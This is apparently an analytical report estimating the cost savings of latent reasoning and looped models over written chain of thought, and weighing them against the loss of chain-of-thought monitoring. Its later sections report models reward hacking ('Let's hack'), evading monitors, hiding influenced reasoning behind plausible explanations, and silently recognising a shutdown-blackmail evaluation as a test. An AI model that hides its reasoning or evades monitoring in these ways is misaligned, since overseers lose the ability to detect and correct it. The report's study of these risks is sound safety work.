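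The threshold is different if most of the inference cost comes from reading the KV cache. With a separate cache for each pass, running 48 layers instead of 24 doubles the cache memory per token. After a long prompt, the total data read from the cache is roughly proportional to the length of the chain, so the chain has to be half as long to break even. After a short prompt, the total is proportional to the square of the length. If *f* is the fraction of the chain that remains, the model breaks even when 2*f*² = 1, so *f* is about 0.71.

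| What dominates the cost | Cut in reasoning tokens needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic or reading the weights | 37% |
| Cache reads, with a prompt much longer than the chain | 50% |
| Cache reads, with a chain much longer than the prompt | 29% |

The threshold rises with the number of passes. On the first basis, the chain would have to be 54% shorter with five passes and 73% shorter with ten.

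These thresholds apply only when the chain of thought is nearly the whole cost, as with a single hard question. The loops also run on the prompt, the tool calls and the answer, which don't get any shorter. In the middle estimate for ordinary services, reasoning accounts for about 33% of serving cost. If looping makes everything 59% more expensive, removing the chain of thought entirely would still leave the total about 6% higher than before. In the high estimate, where reasoning is 72% of serving cost, the model would have to cut its reasoning by about half to break even.

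This way of counting puts loops at a disadvantage because it ignores the better answers they produce. Without loops, a developer would have to pay for a larger model or a longer chain to get the same improvement. Loops may not be the cheapest of the three, but the small German experiment suggests that for mathematics they can be cheaper than extra layers. A model that looped only on difficult tokens would also avoid much of the extra cost for prompts and answers.

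The savings are likely to be modest for a more basic reason. If a problem requires a fixed number of layers to run one after another, a model that runs twice as many layers per token can solve it with half as many tokens, but it still runs the same number of layers in total. Looping then reduces the number of layer runs only by leaving out words that contribute nothing or by getting more useful work out of each run. It does also shorten the text that later tokens have to attend to, which helps most with very long chains.

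Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the choice as a trade-off between the quality and the number of reasoning tokens on a fixed budget. It also explains why developers don't let a model loop until it has solved the problem. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people working through problems in words but none of doing so in hidden states.

### Is GPT-6 Astra a looped model?

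Two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* presents this as fact. Raschka considers it highly likely but notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

If the report is right, Astra's token counts understate how much computation it does compared with an ordinary model, though probably not by much. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping on that scale might replace some written steps, but it couldn't replace thousands within a single token.

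Raschka also doubts that looping is the reason for Astra's short chains. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, which includes a Chinese translation of his article, summarizes his explanation that a more capable model needs less text because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points to the GPT-5.6 family, in which the smaller model, Luna, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance. So even if Astra does use loops, its short chains are not good evidence that loops save money.

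## How much money latent reasoning could save

If latent reasoning replaced most of today's written chains of thought, it would cut the cost of serving models by roughly 15%. That would save about $2.3 billion a year at Anthropic and $7 billion across the industry. But halving the length of the written chains would save slightly more. After that, switching to latent reasoning would save only another 3% to 5% of the original serving cost.

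### A formula for the saving

Four numbers determine the saving:

fraction of serving bill saved = *f* × *q* × (1 − *m* × *c*)

- *f* is the share of the serving bill that goes to reasoning.
- *q* is the share of that reasoning for which a latent method works well enough to use.
- *m* is the step ratio, the number of steps the method needs for each text token in the original chain.
- *c* is the cost of one of those steps, divided by the cost of a text token.

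Suppose a provider spends $100 on serving, including $33 on reasoning. If a latent method handles 80% of the reasoning, it replaces text that cost $26.40. If the step ratio is 0.45 and each latent step costs as much as a text token, the replacement costs $11.88. The provider saves $14.52, or about 15% of the bill.

The formula suits methods such as Coconut and HybridAgent, which leave the cost of the prompt and the answer unchanged. A looped model also does extra computation on those parts, so it would save less than the formula gives.

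### Three scenarios

No company or research group seems to have published an estimate of what latent reasoning would save across a whole AI service. The scenarios below are our own estimates, and all assume that a latent step costs as much as a text token (*c* = 1).

| Scenario | *f* | *q* | *m* | Share of serving bill saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 3% |
| Middle | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 15% |
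| High | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 45% |

The values of *f* come from the earlier estimate that reasoning makes up 33% of serving cost. Varying one component of that estimate at a time gives a range of about 15% to 50%. The estimate leaves out the cost of storing and rereading old reasoning, which matters for agents. Raising *f* to 0.45 to allow for this would increase the middle saving to 20%. A service that specializes in hard problems might spend 60% of its serving bill on reasoning, and would then save 26% with the middle values of *q* and *m* and 54% with the high ones.

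There is little evidence for the value of *q*. When Jung and colleagues let agents choose between latent and written reasoning, the agents chose latent reasoning in 56% of first turns and 92% of third turns on one set of search questions. The low and middle values of *q* are slightly below these figures because the agents were small and the questions fairly easy. A value of 1 would require a latent method that works on everything, including the hardest mathematics, and nobody has built one.

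The low and middle values of *m* come from HybridAgent, whose smallest model took about 65% as many steps as a text agent and whose largest took about 45%. SLT had a lower ratio, 0.28, on competition mathematics and science questions. Using 0.28 in the middle scenario would raise the saving to 19%, but SLT's results come from a weak model that didn't use tools. The high scenario's ratio of 0.10 is close to the best results on mathematics, which came from CODI on wordy chains and from invented symbols on MATH-500, but in both cases the chains were much shorter than those of a leading model.

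### Which value matters most

The table changes one value at a time, starting from the middle scenario.

| Value changed | Range | Share of serving bill saved |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, reasoning's share of the bill | 0.15 to 0.50 | 7% to 22% |
| *q*, share of reasoning replaced | 0.5 to 1.0 | 9% to 18% |
| *m*, step ratio | 0.65 to 0.10 | 9% to 24% |
| *c*, relative cost of a step | 1 to 2.67 | 15% to −5% |

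The cost of a step affects the saving most and is the only one of the four that can turn it into a loss. The value of 2.67 represents a provider that uses speculative decoding to cut the cost of generating text by a factor of 2.67 but can't do the same for latent steps.

That is an extreme case. On busy servers like DeepSeek's, where speculative decoding made replies faster but not cheaper, *c* could be close to 1. It can't be much lower than 1 there, because a latent step skips only a few per cent of the work.

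### What shorter text would have saved anyway

Halving the readable text, the earlier cautious estimate, would save 16.5% of the serving bill in the middle scenario, compared with 14.5% for latent reasoning alone. In the low scenario, shorter text would save 7.5% and latent reasoning less than 3%. Latent reasoning would save more only in the high scenario, where it would save 45% and shorter text 25%.

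The developer could also combine training for brevity with latent reasoning, but the two savings overlap. Suppose a latent method can replace a written chain of 10,000 tokens with 4,500 steps. If training for brevity first cuts the text to 5,000 tokens and the latent phase stays at 4,500 steps, the latent method removes only another 500 steps, which saves about 1% of the original bill. If brevity also halved the latent phase, the extra saving would be about 7%. If brevity cut the text by two-thirds and left the latent phase unchanged, the latent version would be longer than the written one.

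Jung and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much latent reasoning saves beyond shortening the text, because they compared it with agents they had already trained to reason in short text. Their latent agents used 25% fewer tokens than the briefest text agent on a test of tool calls and 38% fewer on search questions. This gives an extra saving of 3% to 5% of the original bill, assuming the middle values of *f* and *q* and text already cut by half.

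This range depends on two small tests with chains of a few hundred tokens. A method that reached the high scenario's ratio of 0.10 would save another 20% even after the text had shrunk by half, so a breakthrough in compression would change the conclusion.

### One task

PitchBook (2026) compares models on a representative agentic task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both have list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the task costs 96 cents on either model if none of the input comes from the cache.

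The provider's cost is much lower than the price the customer pays. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, this task would cost 14 cents to serve. Latent reasoning would save about 2 cents of that in the middle scenario, 0.4 cents in the low one and 6 cents in the high one. The middle saving would be 0.5 to 0.7 cents compared with a model that already writes half as much.

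These figures assume that the model succeeds as often as before. PitchBook calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the cost of an attempt by the expected number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that number is 1 ÷ *p*. A 14.5% saving per attempt therefore disappears if the success rate falls from 90% to 77%. The smaller saving over concise text disappears if the rate falls to about 85% or 86%.

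PitchBook adds that this formula underestimates the cost of repeated attempts with cheap models, because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. An even smaller loss of reliability would therefore cancel the saving. Several latent methods have lost more than five points of accuracy on mathematics.

### One large laboratory

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If 40% of that went to serving customers, the middle value from the earlier estimate, serving cost about $4 billion in the quarter, or $16 billion a year. At 34%, the maximum share in the first half, it would be $13 billion a year.

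The middle scenario would save about $2.3 billion of the $16 billion. Applying the same percentage to revenue, which ran at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, would give almost $10 billion, more than four times the estimated saving.

The saving could be larger than this average suggests, because Anthropic would first stop renting its most expensive chips. According to the filing Rijo quotes, the $5 billion of short-term capacity that Anthropic rented in the quarter "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts. If short-term capacity cost twice as much for the same chips (an invented figure), the middle saving would be $3.4 billion a year instead of $2.3 billion.

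OpenAI's bill is harder to estimate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI kept 70% of its revenue in October 2025 after paying to run models for its paying users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts revenue at $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if the margin hasn't changed, serving paying users costs about $12 billion a year, and the middle scenario would save $1.7 billion. Savings on free users would add to that. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, though free users probably get less reasoning per question.

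### The whole industry

According to The AI Daily Brief, Exponential View estimated the AI industry's revenue at $175 billion a year in mid-2026, after trying to avoid double counting. Anthropic and OpenAI together added about $35 billion to their annualized revenue between the second and third quarters, which would bring the total to at least $210 billion.

The two companies' accounts suggest that serving costs between 15% and 30% of revenue. If the same range holds across the industry, serving costs $32 billion to $63 billion a year, with a midpoint of $47 billion. However, much of the industry's revenue may come from applications built on other companies' models, and those applications could have quite different costs.

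As a rough check, Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts spending on managed inference at $23.1 billion in 2025 and projects $106.8 billion for 2030. Steady growth between those figures would mean about $31 billion in 2026. This is the size of a market, so it includes some suppliers' profits and may leave out models that companies run for their own products, but it is of the same order of magnitude.

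| | Serving cost | Low | Middle | High | Middle, beyond shorter text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agentic task | 14 cents | 0.4 cents | 2 cents | 6 cents | 0.5–0.7 cents |
| Anthropic, per year | $16 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $0.5–0.8 billion |
| Industry, per year | $47 billion | $1.2 billion | $6.8 billion | $21 billion | $1.6–2.4 billion |

The last column is the most relevant to a developer deciding whether to give up readable text, because it excludes savings available with readable text.

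### How large is that?

The closest published figure is Zou and colleagues' cost estimate for HybridAgent, which covers only generation. Their step counts support a saving of about 35% to 55%. If reasoning is a third of a provider's serving bill, cutting reasoning costs by that much would reduce the bill by 12% to 18%. The middle scenario falls within this range.

Ordinary improvements to models have recently saved customers more. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as attributing both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins".

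The saving also looks small compared with the growth in compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold each year. If serving makes up 40% of Anthropic's total compute, the middle scenario would save about 6% of the total, or about 16 days of growth at that rate. The high scenario would save 18%, or about seven weeks of growth.

A saving of $1.7 billion would be about 4% of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). For the industry, the middle saving of $6.8 billion would be less than 1% of annual capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion.

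Customers who mainly want lower prices can already use open models, which cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Yet open models consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens in the paper's data. Many customers evidently care about differences that the benchmarks don't measure, so a developer that gave up some quality to cut costs by 15% could easily lose business.

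### The cost of switching

A developer would have to retrain its models before it could save anything. If this cost $500 million more than ordinary training (an invented figure), Anthropic's middle saving of $2.3 billion a year would repay the extra cost in about 11 weeks. The extra saving over concise text would repay it in 8 to 12 months.

That could be longer than the model stays in heavy use. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually led for only a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of their study had held 20% of the market four months before, and none of them had existed ten months before the study ended. A developer would probably introduce latent reasoning in a new model that it was going to train anyway, which would reduce the one-off cost.

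Slower training would raise the cost of every new model. This is a problem for Coconut but much less so for HybridAgent. If Anthropic spends 60% of its compute on training, research and internal use, that comes to about $24 billion a year. A 10% increase in this cost would cancel the middle estimate of the saving, and a 2% to 3% increase would cancel the extra saving over concise text.

Latent reasoning could also make some of this work cheaper, because models write chains of thought during reinforcement learning too. If a fifth of the $24 billion was spent generating them, latent reasoning would save about $2 billion a year at the middle values of *q* and *m*, almost doubling the total saving. This extra saving depends on reinforcement learning working as well with latent steps as with text, which researchers have shown only in small models.

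The serving software is a smaller expense for a large company. Fifty engineers at $1 million a year each (again invented figures) would cost $50 million, or about 2% of Anthropic's middle saving. The greater risk is that the new software uses the chips less efficiently. A 14.5% drop in the work servers handle per hour would erase the middle saving, and a drop of 4% to 6% would erase the extra saving over concise text.

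Open models face another obstacle. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 companies host some of them, and each host would have to add support for the new method to its software, unless a widely used program such as vLLM added it for everybody.

### What faster answers are worth

A model that takes fewer steps also finishes sooner, and for some customers this would be worth far more than the saving on chips. GPT-6 Astra's measured speed is 45 tokens per second. At that speed, the 12,000 output tokens in PitchBook's task take about four and a half minutes. If 80% of them are reasoning tokens, the wait would be about 94 seconds shorter with the middle values of *q* and *m*.

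If an employee who costs $60 an hour can do nothing else while waiting, saving 94 seconds is worth about $1.57, compared with 2 cents saved on serving. Even if the employee would have lost only 2% of that time, saving it would be worth more than the 2 cents. Saving 94 seconds might be worth nothing for an agent that works overnight.

Some customers pay extra for speed. OpenAI charges $80 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra in fast mode, double the normal price, which adds 48 cents to the price of the output for this task.

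Halving the chain of thought would also shorten the wait by about 107 seconds. Going by Jung and colleagues' results, adding latent reasoning would save another 21 to 32 seconds. Speculative decoding weakens the case for latent reasoning further. If it made text generation 2.67 times as fast but didn't speed up latent steps, the middle scenario's latent model would be slower than the model that wrote out all its reasoning.

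### How cheaper reasoning could raise spending

These estimates assume that people keep running the same number of tasks, but they will probably run more if prices fall. Economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1.2 means that a 1% price cut increases use by about 1.2%. When elasticity is above 1, a price cut increases total spending. This is the condition for the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

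Exponential View estimates an elasticity of 1.2 to 1.8 at the main AI providers, according to Exame. To see what that implies, suppose providers cut the price of every task by 14.5%, in line with the middle scenario. If elasticity *e* stays constant,

new use ÷ old use = (new price ÷ old price)^(−*e*)

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *e*)

| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending |
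|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8% | −8% |
| 1.0 | +17% | none |
| 1.2 | +21% | +3% |
| 1.8 | +33% | +13% |

In this example, price and serving cost fall by the same percentage, so the provider's total serving bill changes in proportion to customers' spending. At Exponential View's elasticities, the industry's $47 billion annual serving bill would rise by between $1.5 billion and $6.3 billion instead of falling by $6.8 billion.

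But a provider need not cut its prices by that much. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, a 14.5% cut in serving cost saves only about 2% of the price. If the provider passed on exactly that saving, use would rise by 3% to 4%. Its total serving bill would still fall by 11% to 12%, while customers would spend slightly more than before. Whether cheaper reasoning increases the total bill depends on pricing as well as demand. Anthropic has said that it preserved its margins when it lowered the cost of its models, which suggests that prices fell roughly in line with costs.

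### How good is the evidence for 1.2 to 1.8?

The evidence on how price affects token use is weak, mainly because models improved while prices fell. The average price of a million tokens dropped from $17 to $2 in about two years, and Exame reports that models' scores on a capability index from Epoch AI rose from 112 to 158 over the same period. Total token use grew 14-fold in one year. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, elasticity would be about 2.5, well above Exponential View's own range. Better models and the spread of agents must explain part of the growth, but their effects are hard to separate from that of price.

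Demirer and colleagues tried to do this with data from OpenRouter. Many companies host the same open model there at different prices, so the researchers could track daily price changes while the model stayed the same. They found an elasticity just above 1 for a particular model at a particular host.

The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. When one host cuts its price, some of its new business comes from other hosts of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. The researchers concluded that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run, but said they couldn't fully rule out that hosts sometimes changed prices because demand had changed.

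Demand could respond more strongly over several years. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how lower prices can make it worthwhile to use models for tasks that were previously too expensive. If automating a task is worth 50 cents to a company, the company won't do it at 55 cents but might at 47. Building new products around cheaper models also takes time, so a study of daily prices can't detect the demand those products add.

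*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42 from a simulation in which the price halves. The simulation illustrates the paper's theory, which already predicts a Jevons effect, so the result is not independent evidence about real customers.

Evidence is mixed on whether price limits how much companies use AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports an economist's warning that falling prices are increasing companies' total spending. Citadel Securities argues that cost-conscious customers are moving to cheaper models, while lower prices also create new uses. But DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, quotes a report by Exponential View that calls AI "a rounding error" in the accounts of even the highest-spending companies. If so, price may not limit their use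 of AI.

Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Some of that growth may have been a response to lower prices, but it is hard to tell how much, because Anthropic also released new models and rented more chips during the quarter.

An elasticity of about 1 seems a reasonable assumption for the next year or so, though it could be higher later. At exactly 1, a proportional price cut would leave total spending unchanged, and customers would get 17% more work for the same money.

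### What "saving" means when chips are scarce

At present, cheaper reasoning might mainly provide extra capacity. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply across the industry. A company with unmet demand can use the freed chips immediately, without cutting its prices.

If each task took 14.5% less computing, Anthropic could serve 17% more tasks on the same chips. If customers bought all the extra capacity at third-quarter prices, that could bring in up to $11.5 billion a year, five times the $2.3 billion reduction in cost. If the text had first shrunk by half, latent reasoning would add only 4% to 6% more capacity, worth up to about $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

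Much of Anthropic's spending couldn't fall quickly anyway. The company has to pay for most of its long-term contracts whether or not it uses the chips, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Sacra. Its contract with SpaceXAI is one of the more flexible ones, because either side will be able to end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of that contract at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so the middle estimate of a year's saving would cover less than one month.

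A developer could also spend the saving on more reasoning per task. With the middle values of *q* and *m*, latent reasoning would cut the cost of a chain by 44%, so the same money would buy about 1.8 times as much reasoning. This would probably raise scores on hard problems somewhat.

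## Whether the saving would persuade developers to give up readable reasoning

The saving alone probably won't persuade the leading developers to give up readable reasoning, because they could lose far more if they no longer understood their models well enough to release them. But chains of thought are already becoming less informative for other reasons, so developers may eventually have less to lose by switching.

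### The case for switching

Latent reasoning might cut serving costs by about 15%, or by 3% to 5% if developers have already shortened the reasoning text. The time it saves could be worth much more to a waiting customer. Competition rewards cheap, fast models, so if one company switched, its rivals would be under pressure to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to take that pressure seriously. After The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, he wrote in a statement quoted by Raschka that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

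Vectors would also be harder for rivals to copy. Zou and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues, who fed the encrypted reasoning that providers return to customers to a related model and got the original text back word for word. If the reasoning never exists as text, nobody can recover it this way. But copying may not be the companies' main worry. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes it as a secondary reason for hiding o1's chain of thought, the main one being to avoid future pressure to train the reasoning to look good.

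Some people think reasoning in words is wasteful. Alberto, in *Inside the AI Industry's Most Expensive Mistake*, calls written reasoning a prosthesis. He points out that Einstein said words played no role in his thinking, and that brain scans show the language network inactive while people do logic or write programs. This is weak evidence about language models, which learn from human writing. Alberto concedes that AI companies have found no other way to make models think through their answers at scale.

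Korbak recalls in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that ten years earlier researchers expected AI agents to be black boxes that reasoned in vectors, but text-based models proved them wrong. In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional leading company adds vector-based reasoning to its models in March 2027. That date is still ahead, so the forecast can't be judged yet.

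### The case for keeping text

Reasoning in text works with the reinforcement learning and serving software that developers already use, whereas HybridAgent needed custom software and has worked only in small models. Training models to write shorter reasoning achieves most of the saving without custom software.

Developers also use chains of thought to find out what went wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Chains can also expose bugs in a test or show that a model has memorized the answers.

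The paper explains why the text is so informative. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so an ordinary transformer can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down as a token. Any long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Continuous thoughts remove this bottleneck by sending the last layer's output straight back to the first, and loops reduce it.

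The chain of thought is still an incomplete record, because a model can do some reasoning within its layers. Some harmful actions also require hardly any reasoning. Even so, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

Monitoring also has commercial value, because a developer that can't tell what its model is doing may have to delay the release. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. At Anthropic, latent reasoning would save an estimated $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion a year beyond what shorter text could save. A delay that cost the company 1% of its annual revenue, or about $680 million at the third-quarter rate, would roughly cancel that saving. OpenAI already monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools,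 at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Developers may also need readable reasoning to make a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that basing a safety case on a model's reasoning works only if the best models keep chains that people can monitor. Keeping them monitorable might require training another model to translate the reasoning into text.

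### What the companies have said and done

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. They also warned that a firm promise to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety methods.

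OpenAI has followed much of this advice. It has released data and code from its monitorability tests and added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, to their system cards (the safety reports published with its models). Pachocki writes that the company has tried to avoid training on the content of the reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. But it accidentally graded some chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research judges in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's follow-up investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models.

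OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. This is weaker than a promise to keep readable text. The same passage mentions other kinds of monitoring, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

OpenAI has also become less confident in what the text reveals. Earlier in 2026, it described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring that reasoning was "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls, which OpenAI often has to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any reasoning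 down. All of this can happen without latent steps. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, is deeply worried by the trend and wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

### How much readability is lost

Even readable chains can become less informative as they get shorter. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol monitor models by answering questions about what they had done, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra's chains than with Sol's own at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some almost empty, that often left out the evidence the monitor needed.

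On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. It remained on two others because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer the researchers had influenced. Astra was also better than Sol at evading monitors when testers told it to.

These results give some reason to doubt that shorter chains of thought are a safe alternative to latent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warned that a length penalty could make a model skip important steps. Astra may write less partly because it makes fewer mistakes, as Raschka argues, but in OpenAI's tests its chains of thought had also lost information that a monitor needed.

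HybridAgent's developers tested how much its visible text reveals when the latent steps stay hidden. A monitor read the text and tool results for 560 mathematics problems and predicted whether each answer was correct. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one. For the 8B models, a strong monitor scored 0.96 with HybridAgent and 0.94 with the text agent. For the 14B models, it scored 0.99 with both.

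That is encouraging, but detecting a wrong answer in mathematics is very different from detecting sabotage. The visible text also contained less of the reasoning. Zou and colleagues emphasize that HybridAgent's text had more key steps per 100 tokens than the 8B text agent's (0.72 compared with 0.57). But HybridAgent wrote only about half as many tokens, which works out to roughly 2.2 key steps per problem instead of 3.4.

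A developer can probably recover much of the rest by listing the word nearest to each latent vector, because HybridAgent's adapter learned to imitate one word at a time. Some of the other latent training methods that Zou and colleagues examined produced mostly unreadable words. A method that packed more reasoning into each step would save more money, but its reasoning would probably be harder to read.

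*20 ГБ и ноутбук* reports that in Thinking Machines' tests on looping, more passes did not markedly worsen results on tests for hidden harmful behavior. This is also reassuring, but the model was small, and its time horizon of 37 seconds without chain of thought leaves little room for hidden planning.

The best ordinary models can already do more than that. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5's three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make complex long-term plans to gain power. They expect monitoring could become substantially less effective within a few years even if developers never adopt latent reasoning.

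### Translating internal activity into text

If software could reliably translate a model's internal activity into words, developers would have less need for written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this. The tool trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe, in words, a vector from inside that model, and the other learns to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards them for making the reconstruction match the original, so the description has to contain information about the vector.

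Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It did not blackmail him and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the translated vectors included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The Decoder reports that the translations showed the model recognizing a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, its written reasoning almost never mentioned this.

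These translations can be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. Translating every latent step would also take a lot of computation. With the middle step ratio of 0.45, each latent step saves about as much computation as writing 1.2 text tokens. If the translator is as large as the model, describing each step in two tokens would use more computation than latent reasoning saves. With descriptions of 50 tokens (an invented figure), a developer could translate only about one step in 40 before the saving disappeared. Looking up the nearest word takes much less computation, but it works only if the vectors stay close to words.

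Anthropic's need for such tools is growing even without latent steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating internal activity, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough as a primary defense. Better monitors would make ordinary models safer, but would also weaken one of the main arguments against latent reasoning.

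### What is known about deployed models

No leading developer appears to have disclosed that a deployed model reasons in continuous thoughts. Thinking Machines describes Inkling 2 Mini as a looped model, but it is far less capable than the best models.

OpenAI has disclosed GPT-6 Astra's drop in monitorability and approximate depth of computation, but hasn't confirmed that the model uses loops. Raschka points out that a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's description of the depth. In the same statement, Pachocki attributes the drop in monitorability to causes that don't depend on changes in architecture.

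Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos 5.2 describes what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. It doesn't show that the model's architecture has changed, because ordinary models have been getting better at reasoning this way for years.

Customers see at most a summary of the reasoning, so they might not notice a switch to latent reasoning unless the developer disclosed it. Korbak and colleagues suggested that a developer that deploys a model with an unmonitorable architecture should document the decision in the model's system card.
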